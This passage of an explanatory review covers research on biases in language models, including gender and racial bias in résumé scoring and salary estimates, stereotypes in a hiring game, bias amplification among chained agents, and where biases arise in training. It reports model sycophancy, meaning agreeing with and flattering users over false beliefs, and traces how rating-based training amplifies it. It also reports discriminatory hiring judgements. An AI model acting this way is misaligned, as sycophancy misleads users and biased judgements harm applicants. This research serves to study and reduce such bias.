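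The direction of human bias is less consistent for gender. Employers have favoured men for some jobs and women for others, and the pattern has changed over time. A model that favours women may therefore reverse the human bias in one occupation and share it in another.

### Higher scores for women

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues generated about 361,000 résumés for twenty entry-level jobs. They drew the work experience, education and skills at random from realistic distributions and gave each résumé a name that suggested a gender and a race. GPT-3.5 scored each résumé from 0 to 100. Since qualifications were random, large gender and racial groups should have had equal average scores.

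The table shows the differences from white men. The last column assumes that an employer hires everyone who scores at least 80, about 35 per cent of applicants.

| Applicants | Difference in score | Difference in chance of being hired |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 points |
| White men | 0 | 0 |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 points |

Women scored 0.45 points higher than men on average. Black women scored 0.16 points higher than white women, but Black men scored 0.30 points lower than white men. These differences partly cancel out when applicants are compared by race alone, with Black applicants scoring only 0.07 points lower than white applicants on average.

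Such small differences can affect hiring because GPT-3.5 usually gave scores in multiples of five. An average difference of 0.4 could mean that 8 per cent of résumés moved up five points, and some of those would cross the threshold.

VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes the later version of the study, published in *PNAS Nexus*, that added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. All five models gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

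Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, had 22 models choose between pairs of candidates for 70 professions, swapping the names on the résumés. According to Gainrep's *AI hiring favors women over equally qualified men, study finds*, the models chose the woman in 56.9 per cent of more than 30,000 decisions. A forced choice magnifies small preferences, because even a tiny advantage can decide the winner every time if two candidates are otherwise equal. The result therefore does not necessarily show a stronger preference than a difference of half a point out of 100.

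### Higher salaries for men

Not every experiment finds that models favour women. The University of Washington reports that three models ranking résumés favoured white-associated names 85 per cent of the time and female-associated names only 11 per cent of the time. They never favoured Black men's names over white men's. These were embedding models, which compare texts by turning them into lists of numbers, unlike a chatbot that reads a résumé and scores it.

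Keita and colleagues tested chat models on a different task, estimating salaries. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, without changing the work history, education or skills. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and models from DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral then estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior expert with fairness training.

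All five models gave men higher average estimates in both roles, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent, or about $800 to $2,300 on a salary of $80,000. The gap remained in all five models when they played the fairness-trained expert. Differences by race were less consistent.

However, the versions differed in wording as well as name. Men's résumés included words such as "decisive" and women's included words such as "empathetic", to reflect how people often describe male and female candidates. To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues combined each kind of wording with each gender on 300 résumés. The "male" wording raised the estimate for all four models in both roles. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it for three models in the ordinary role and one in the expert role. Where the effect of name, title and pronouns was clear, it made up between a third and three fifths of the total gap.

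GPT-3.5 therefore scored women higher in one experiment and estimated higher salaries for men in another. The differences in wording and task may each explain some of this. Men on average earn more than comparable women, so a model trying to predict an applicant's salary could give men a higher figure without considering them better qualified. The estimate would still disadvantage women if an employer used it to set their pay.

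*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in a Japanese context, suggests that the direction of gender bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in job advertisements. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names, and found that adding any name raised scores in some models and lowered them in others. A Claude model rated one human resources résumé higher when it had either a man's or a woman's name, while a DeepSeek model did so only for women's names.

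### Is the gender bias inverted?

An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women whether a job's share of women was above or below average. This bias is inverted for jobs where employers favour men, is in the same direction as the human bias where they favour women, and is novel where they have no preference, so "inverted" is too broad a label for the overall result. The salary gap runs in the same direction as the pay gap between men and women at work.

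The racial results are easier to compare with human results. Averaged over equal numbers of men and women in each racial group, GPT-3.5's hiring figures are 0.55 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for white applicants. The gap in employers' replies is in the same direction but larger, at 2.1 points. The comparison is rough because an employer's reply is not the same as a score above 80, and a different threshold would change the model's gap.

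Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which adding realistic details about the employer produced differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent this. A firm that tests a model with a bare prompt could miss a bias that appears when the model handles real applications. To classify these biases properly, researchers would need to send the same applications to models and employers, for the same jobs and in the same year.

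### New stereotypes from trial and error

Models can also form stereotypes about groups they have never encountered. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted a game that psychologists had run with people. The player fills jobs in an imaginary city with members of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and one applicant from each group. The player sees whether the chosen applicant succeeds and tries to get as many successes as possible.

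Every applicant has a 90 per cent chance of success at every job, but the player doesn't know this. A stereotype can then form as follows:

1. A vacancy for a doctor comes up. The player knows nothing about the groups and happens to choose a Tufa.
2. The Tufa succeeds, as nine in ten applicants would. The player now has one good result for Tufa doctors and none for the others.
3. At the next similar vacancy, another Tufa looks like the safest choice. This one probably succeeds too.
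4. The player tries a Weki as a janitor, which also works, and starts giving similar jobs to the Weki.
5. Because no Weki gets a chance as a doctor, the player never finds out that they would do just as well.

To measure the result, Wu and colleagues divided the jobs into four types and calculated how evenly each group was spread across them:

*stratification = 2 − average entropy of the groups' jobs*

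Entropy is 2 when a group's jobs are spread equally over all four types, 1 when they are split equally between two, and 0 when they are all of one type. Stratification therefore runs from 0 for an even spread to 2 for complete separation. Random hiring also scores above zero, because 40 jobs rarely divide evenly by chance.

| Player | Stratification |
|---|---|
| Random hiring | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
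| Qwen2.5-72B, reasoning first | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

On average, the leading models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored about twice as far above random hiring as people did. Newer and larger models also separated the groups more than their predecessors. When answering directly, Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku.

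Wu and colleagues call these biases novel because the groups are invented. By the definitions used here, the tendency to separate the groups is amplified, since people also show it on the same task, but less strongly. The groups that ended up in each type of job changed from run to run about as much as they did with people, which suggests that the particular stereotypes mostly arose during the game. Claude Sonnet 4's assignments were more consistent when it answered directly, so it may have had a fixed preference for certain names or positions in the list.

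A player in this game loses nothing by sticking with a successful choice such as the Tufa, because every strategy averages 36 successes in 40 rounds. But the same habit can hide real differences between groups. In another version, each group had a 90 per cent chance of success at one type of job and between 75 and 85 per cent at the others. Afterwards, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a job 26.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Doubling the number of rounds did not help. An early success is weak evidence that a group is the best, because even the worst group succeeds three times out of four.

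Making the models' answers more random barely reduced the separation. Adding an explicit reward for diversity worked much better, bringing almost every model except Gemini below the level of random hiring. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding diversity can lower the number of successful hires if groups differ in something relevant, such as education. Giving the models information about individuals can also help. In a similar task about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education reduced stratification by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and tattoo shape.

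### When agents read each other's reasons

Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, tested what happens when agents build on one another's choices, rather than on their own as in the hiring game. They adapted 70 scenarios from a discrimination test by Anthropic, such as deciding who should get an organ transplant, and gave each scenario three candidates of different ages, genders and races. The first agent split 100 per cent among the candidates according to its preference and gave its reasons. Later agents read the earlier reasoning before giving their own percentages.

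The researchers used the Gini index to measure how unequal the percentages were. Equal shares score zero, a split of 60, 20 and 20 scores 0.267, and a split of 70, 20 and 10 scores 0.400. If the first agent gave 60, 20 and 20 and a later agent gave 70, 20 and 10, the index would have grown by a factor of 1.5.

The preferences became more unequal along simple chains of four agents. Giving the agents different professions or roles didn't stop this, although an agent told to criticise the earlier reasoning sometimes reduced the inequality temporarily. In a more complex system that repeated the discussion four times, the index rose to 2.04 times its starting value with GPT-4o mini, 1.20 times with DeepSeek-R1 and 1.44 times with a mix of the two. Li and colleagues suggest that a small, arbitrary preference becomes a written reason, which later agents treat as evidence.

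The experiment makes discrimination more likely than in ordinary use, because the prompt tells agents to consider "age, race, gender, and other demographic characteristics". The index also doesn't show whom the agents favour, so a system that favoured a different group in every scenario could score as high as one that always favoured the same group. In a separate count of final choices, a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents favoured younger people, women and Black people.

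In another example, Li and colleagues added a sentence to a visa decision saying that young people are often behind innovative achievements. The first Gemini 3.1 Pro agent strongly favoured the youngest applicant, and the later agents reinforced its choice. Without the sentence, the preferences stayed balanced. This is only one example, but it shows how retrieved text could sway a whole group of agents.

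No people took part, so the growth is relative to the first agent rather than a human baseline. A human committee whose members read one another's notes might become just as one-sided.

### Does each generation amplify human bias?

Marin-Llobet and colleagues draw on several of these findings to argue that training models to follow human preferences teaches them to give unbiased answers to direct questions but leaves the underlying associations in place. In their account, these associations still affect the models' decisions, are often stronger than in people, and grow with each generation. People then adopt the models' biases, and the resulting decisions become training data for the next models.

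Of these tests, the hiring game provides the best evidence because it includes human participants and shows an increase in bias between model generations. The dialect experiment also supports the idea that a model can have a bias that direct questions do not reveal.

The résumé experiments fit the argument less well. When a résumé carries a woman's name, many models favour it, even though they aren't asked about women directly. An amplified human bias against women is hard to reconcile with this result. VoxDev suggests that developers may have overcompensated when trying to remove bias. If so, the training changed the models' decisions as well as what they say about gender. In the comparison with employers, GPT-3.5 also had a smaller average racial gap than the humans did.

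How bias changes across model generations also depends on the test. Wu and colleagues note that newer models do better on standard single-question stereotype tests. Marin-Llobet and colleagues accept this, but argue that hidden biases keep growing. Reasoning greatly reduced bias in some association tests, which is evidence against that as a general rule. Outside social judgement, more advanced models also gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs. The résumé studies cannot resolve the disagreement, because even the experiment Keita and colleagues published in November 2026 used models several generations behind the current ones.

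An experiment at the University of Washington provides direct evidence for one step of the feedback loop. In it, 528 people chose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI system. They showed little bias without the system's recommendations but copied its racial preferences when they saw its recommendations. Marin-Llobet and colleagues add that participants resisted only when the bias was extreme. However, the experiment did not test whether such decisions make later models more biased. If they do, the loop could also spread a preference for women, or any other bias that models have.

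Marin-Llobet and colleagues contrast the models with people, who they say have become less biased over the centuries. That may be true over that long a period, but the field experiments found little change in racial discrimination in hiring. Lehr, one of the three researchers, owns shares in a company that works on removing bias from machine-learning models.

They propose a public register of biases, compiled by running the same tests on every model. They also ask AI companies to keep older models available to researchers. Together, these steps would show whether bias is growing from one generation of models to the next. To show that models amplify human bias, the register would also need results from people on the same tests.

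## Training experiments on where the biases come from

A public register could show that a bias is growing from one generation of models to the next, but not why. To find the cause, researchers have to change one part of a model's training, keep the rest the same, and see whether the bias changes. Pretraining a large model again costs too much, so most of these experiments change only the fine-tuning of small or old models. They are still the best evidence on whether a bias comes from human writing, from the people who rate answers, or from something that has no human counterpart.

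### Before and after instruction tuning

The comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1 on moral dilemmas suggested that the omission and "no" biases come from chat fine-tuning. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) similarly compared models on three other biases before and after instruction tuning, the part of fine-tuning in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good answers.

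One of the three was the certainty effect, the tendency to overvalue a sure thing. The control prompt offers a choice between a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The treatment prompt multiplies both chances by four, so the choice is between an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Someone with stable preferences should choose the same amount both times, but people tend to choose the $4,000 in the control and the $3,000 in the treatment.

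The second was the decoy effect, and the third was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. People often accept the argument "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent," which is invalid but has a true conclusion.

The score is the share of treatment prompts in which the model picks the option the bias favours, minus the same share for control prompts. The table shows the scores before and after tuning. The tuned version of GPT-3 is text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback.

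| Bias | GPT-3 | T5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy for the cheaper option | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
| Decoy for the dearer option | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |

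The certainty and belief scores rose in all three model families, although the rise in T5's certainty effect could be due to chance. The decoy results are mixed, partly for reasons unrelated to decoys. GPT-3 nearly always chose the last option on the list. The tuned T5 chose the more expensive product almost every time even without a decoy, so adding one could hardly make that product more popular. Nobody tested people on these prompts, so the expected direction of human bias comes from theory.

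A score near zero before tuning also doesn't prove that the bias was absent. A pretrained model continues text and may not try to answer a question, in which case its output wouldn't show a preference for the certain $3,000. When the prompt began with a few unrelated examples of someone making a choice, the pretrained Mistral model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned model's score without examples. Tuning seems to have brought out a bias that Mistral already had. The other pretrained models' scores stayed low with examples, so this explanation doesn't cover every case.

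### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, designed an experiment to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. If a bias comes from the fine-tuning data, two different models fine-tuned on the same data should end up with similar biases. If it comes from pretraining, a model should keep it whichever data set it is fine-tuned on.

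The researchers used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the data sets that had originally turned each into an assistant. They fine-tuned each model on its own data set and, separately, on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination, which produced twelve models. The seed determines details such as the order of the training examples, so differences between seeds show how much of a bias is due to chance. They then scored the models on 32 biases, 30 of them from the battery by Malberg and colleagues.

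OLMo and T5 suited the test because fine-tuning had pushed some of their biases in opposite directions. On valid arguments, OLMo's belief bias had gone from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50. After the swap, the direction of the bias still followed the pretrained model, with negative scores for most models built on OLMo and positive scores for most built on T5.

For the whole set of biases, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as coordinates and measured the distances between models.

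| Models grouped by | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | How much closer within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 11% |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 4% |
| Chance | 1.253 | 1.267 | 1% |

Pretraining matters more than fine-tuning data. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned, so the researchers' own fine-tuning method, which used less compute, is less likely to have produced the result. But the 11 per cent difference is modest, and a lot of variation remains within each group. Some biases were close to zero with one random seed and much larger with another, so the result of a study that measures a single bias in a single fine-tuned model may be partly due to chance.

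"Pretraining" here covers every difference between the two models before fine-tuning, including their size, architecture and training text. Both data sets consist of example answers, so the swap doesn't test the effect of training a model on people's ratings.

Within those limits, the two studies are compatible. Instruction tuning makes many biases visible, while pretraining has more influence on their direction. It is less clear why a bias takes one direction rather than the other. Training on human text evidently does not guarantee a human bias, since OLMo and T5 both learned from human writing, yet one ended up with the human belief bias on valid arguments and the other with its opposite.

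### Errors that follow the frequency of text

Some errors have a clear source in pretraining. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that a language model will do better on tasks and answers that are common in its training text, even when these are no easier than rare ones. They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with puzzles that a simple procedure always solves.

One was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". To decode a message, you count back the same number of places. The prompt gave the shift and an example.

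| Shift | Why it is common or rare in online text | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The simplest illustration of a cipher | 82% |
| 2 | No particular use | 2% |
| 3 | Julius Caesar's cipher | 76% |

GPT-4 also got at least half the messages right with a shift of 13, which people use on internet forums, but under 3 per cent with each of the remaining shifts. Difficulty can't explain this, because a shift of 2 requires less counting than a shift of 3.

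The probability of the answer also affected accuracy. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the hidden text was an ordinary sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words. Its mistakes could be fluent. When "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

McCoy and colleagues did not test people on the ciphers. They reason that someone who can undo a shift of 3 has understood the procedure and can also undo a shift of 2. That is hard to dispute, so the effect of the shift is probably a novel bias. The effect of the answer's probability is less clearly novel, because a person decoding nonsense might also "correct" it into something sensible.

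McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of five tasks, where earlier models had shown large gaps. The gap returned when the tasks became harder, for example when o1 had to sort words that all began with *i* into reverse alphabetical order. o1 was also still more accurate when the correct answer was more probable. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable.

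Even where o1 was equally accurate on both versions of a task, it sometimes used more reasoning tokens on the rare one. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly, but used far more tokens than for first letters. Better instructions can also help. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), automatically generated instructions improved decoding most for the less common shifts, possibly because they explained how to continue past the end of the alphabet.

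o1 is now an old model, but the tendency to favour familiar text that it showed on these ciphers would also explain why several models answered "switch" in the Monty Hall variant where the contestant should stay.

### Agreement with the user

People's ratings are another possible source of bias. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, with answers to the same requests from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists.

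People endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in 39 per cent of their answers. Cheng and colleagues report that the models' rate was 48 per cent higher. They seem to mean percentage points, because their headline figure of 49 per cent is the average of 48, 51 and 47 from three sets of questions. That would put the models at about 87 per cent, while a relative increase would put them at about 58 per cent. The bias is amplified on either reading, provided the popular replies represent what people would ordinarily say.

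The other two sets of questions make weaker comparisons. For one, the researchers selected 2,000 disputes from "Am I the Asshole?" in which the forum's verdict went against the user. The models sided with the user in 51 per cent of them. The human figure was 0 per cent because of how the disputes were selected, though individual readers would have sided with some of those users. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) adds that a gap between model and human judgements may also reflect a general difference in moral views rather than sycophancy.

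One way to avoid this problem is to tell the same story from both sides. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) did this for 1,000 disputes and counted how often a model told both parties that they were not at fault. It also measured how often the models validated users, softened criticism or accepted a user's description of events in cases where the forum had blamed the user. It tested each model through both its consumer app and the interface that developers and most researchers use. The table combines all four measures.

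| Model | Consumer app | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Not all of these rates are evidence of a fault, since softening criticism can simply be polite. The difference between the columns is more informative. An app's hidden instructions and other software can change a bias, just as training can. On the two-sided disputes, DeepSeek excused both parties 82.3 per cent of the time through the developer interface but 43 per cent in the app. Klem and Peters could not tell which feature of the apps was responsible.

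### How ratings reward agreement

Developers who train a model on human ratings usually do it in two steps. First, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Then the developers adjust the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores higher. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this procedure makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs.

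In the simplest case, all agreeing answers to a question get one score and all correcting answers get another. The effect of training is then

*new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × score gap)*

where β measures how strongly the training pushes towards high scores. The score gap comes from the raters. If they prefer the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time, the gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or 0.405.

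Suppose a model starts out agreeing with a certain false belief 30 per cent of the time (odds of 0.43). With β = 1, training multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the model agrees 39 per cent of the time. With β = 3, training multiplies the odds by 1.5 three times, and the model agrees 59 per cent of the time, so a mild preference among the raters nearly doubles the rate of agreement. If the raters had preferred the correction by the same margin, the rate with β = 3 would have fallen to 11 per cent.

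The effect of training also depends on how often the model already agrees with a particular falsehood. If it almost never does, training has little agreement to amplify, so sycophancy should grow most where the model was unsure to begin with.

Raters might prefer agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. In the 2025 preprint of their study, Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, including when they discussed a real conflict of their own with the model.

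Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. When they then sampled several answers from a model and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest.

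Reward models favoured the truth more often than not, and training on ratings does not make a model more sycophantic about everything. The harm is concentrated in the minority of questions where the reward model scores a sycophantic answer above a truthful one. The mathematics assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, but the predicted pattern also appeared in the selection test, which does not rely on those assumptions.

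Training could plausibly amplify a human bias if the people who compare answers lean slightly one way, the reward model learns that leaning, and optimisation then strengthens it. It is not known whether the omission bias in moral dilemmas grew this way, because nobody has measured how a reward model scores those answers.

### When choosing well teaches a shortcut

Training can produce a bias even when the raters are unbiased. Song and colleagues, who measured agents' preferences for particular websites, also trained three small models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Tulu 3 8B) to choose the better of two products. In each of 5,000 training examples, one product met the user's requirements better, and training made the model more likely to choose it. The reward depended only on which product the model chose.

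The researchers labelled the products with invented shop names, such as Kelto and Varnis, and controlled how often each name appeared on the better product. They then tested the models on pairs of products that met the requirements equally well. In a second version, they used the names of Amazon and three of its competitors.

| How often the shop had the better product in training | Invented shop chosen in the test | Amazon chosen in the test |
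|---|---|---|
| No training | About 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| 50% of examples | About 50% | 49.7–51.9% |
| 80% of examples | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
| 20% of examples | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

The models learned to use the shop's name as a shortcut because, during training, it helped predict which product was better. They still followed the name in the test, where it had no predictive value.

This resembles the way people learn reputations. A shopper who had found the better product at Kelto four times out of five might choose Kelto again when two offers looked equally good, but nobody tested people on the same examples. The experiment shows only that training can create such a preference, and the data behind commercial models may not contain this pattern. However, in the real search results, sites whose items better met users' requirements also tended to have higher preference scores, which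 supports the idea that commercial models learn preferences this way.

The Amazon result qualifies the conclusion of the swapping experiment, in which most biases remained recognisable after the fine-tuning data changed. Song and colleagues removed or reversed a preference with just 5,000 examples, probably because their examples dealt directly with the choice being tested, while the swapped data sets were general collections of tasks and conversations. Fine-tuning can remove or reverse a bias, but developers may need to know which bias they are looking for.

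### Attention that looks only backwards

A position bias can arise independently of the training data. Language models process text as a sequence of tokens. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token with information from other tokens. In most chatbots, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. This restriction, called the causal mask, prevents the model from using the token it is supposed to predict.

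Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that, in a simplified network, the mask favours early text whatever the text contains. To see why, suppose there are three tokens, and each divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. The first attends only to itself, the second splits its attention in half, and the third splits it in thirds. The table shows how much each original token contributes to the third token as the number of layers grows.

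| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| 4 | 89% | 10% | 1% |

After one layer, the second token contains information from the first. When the third token draws on the second in the next layer, it indirectly gets more information from the first. Each extra layer repeats this, and with enough layers the first token's share approaches 100 per cent.

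Real models are less extreme. They also encode the distance between tokens, usually in a way that favours nearby text, so the end of a prompt gains influence too. Each layer also carries over a copy of its input, which preserves some of the original information. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) includes these copies and predicts that influence will often be U-shaped, high at both ends and low in the middle. Across 30 combinations of model and data set, its average error in predicting the measured influence was about 85 per cent lower than that of a theory based on attention alone.

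*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes position bias to the mask, on the grounds that a sequence of words has no such bias of its own. This is slightly overstated, because writers often put the main point first, and a model could learn from this that early text matters more. But the theorem shows that a model would tend to favour early text even if its training data did not.

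The theory fits the shopping agents that inspected products in the middle of a list less often than those at either end. It does not explain why GPT-4.1 favoured the first product on a page and Claude Sonnet 4 the second. A product can have more influence on the model's calculations without the model preferring to buy it, and later training can redirect that influence.

People also remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, but their U-shaped curve has a different cause from the models' curve. A shopper can reconsider the first product after reading about the last, whereas in a model with a causal mask, later products cannot affect how the tokens describing the first one are processed.

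### Remedies borrowed from psychology

If similar biases can have different causes in people and models, a remedy that works on people may not work on models. Psychologists often recommend slowing down, but longer reasoning did not reduce the models' biases on textbook vignettes. Training o1 to reason did nearly close the performance gap between common and rare puzzles. Reasoning probably helped there because a model can solve a cipher by following a procedure step by step, while an anchoring problem gives no rule for how far to move from the anchor.

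Flattery calls for different treatment too. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) points out that people flatter deliberately, to get something, while a model's sycophancy comes from its training. An employer can make feedback anonymous so that staff gain nothing by flattering the boss. A model already gains nothing by flattery when it answers, so the incentive has to be changed in training. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example with the 60 per cent preference, a penalty of 0.405 would exactly cancel that preference. Agreement is hard to detect reliably, especially when an answer only hints at it, and the researchers have not tested their penalty in training.

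Removing the misleading cue is more promising, because it works whatever the cause of the bias. A developer can hide the names of websites from an agent, just as orchestras have musicians audition behind a screen. When Song and colleagues did this, the advantage of favoured sites shrank by 5.8 percentage points on average, and the disadvantage of avoided sites by 5.9. Some preference remained, perhaps because the items differed in other ways. Hiding names also has a drawback if the user has good reason to care where a product comes from.

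A developer cannot hide an option's position in a list, but can show the agent the same list in several orders and combine the choices. This is easier with a model that starts afresh with each list than with people, who remember what they picked the first time.
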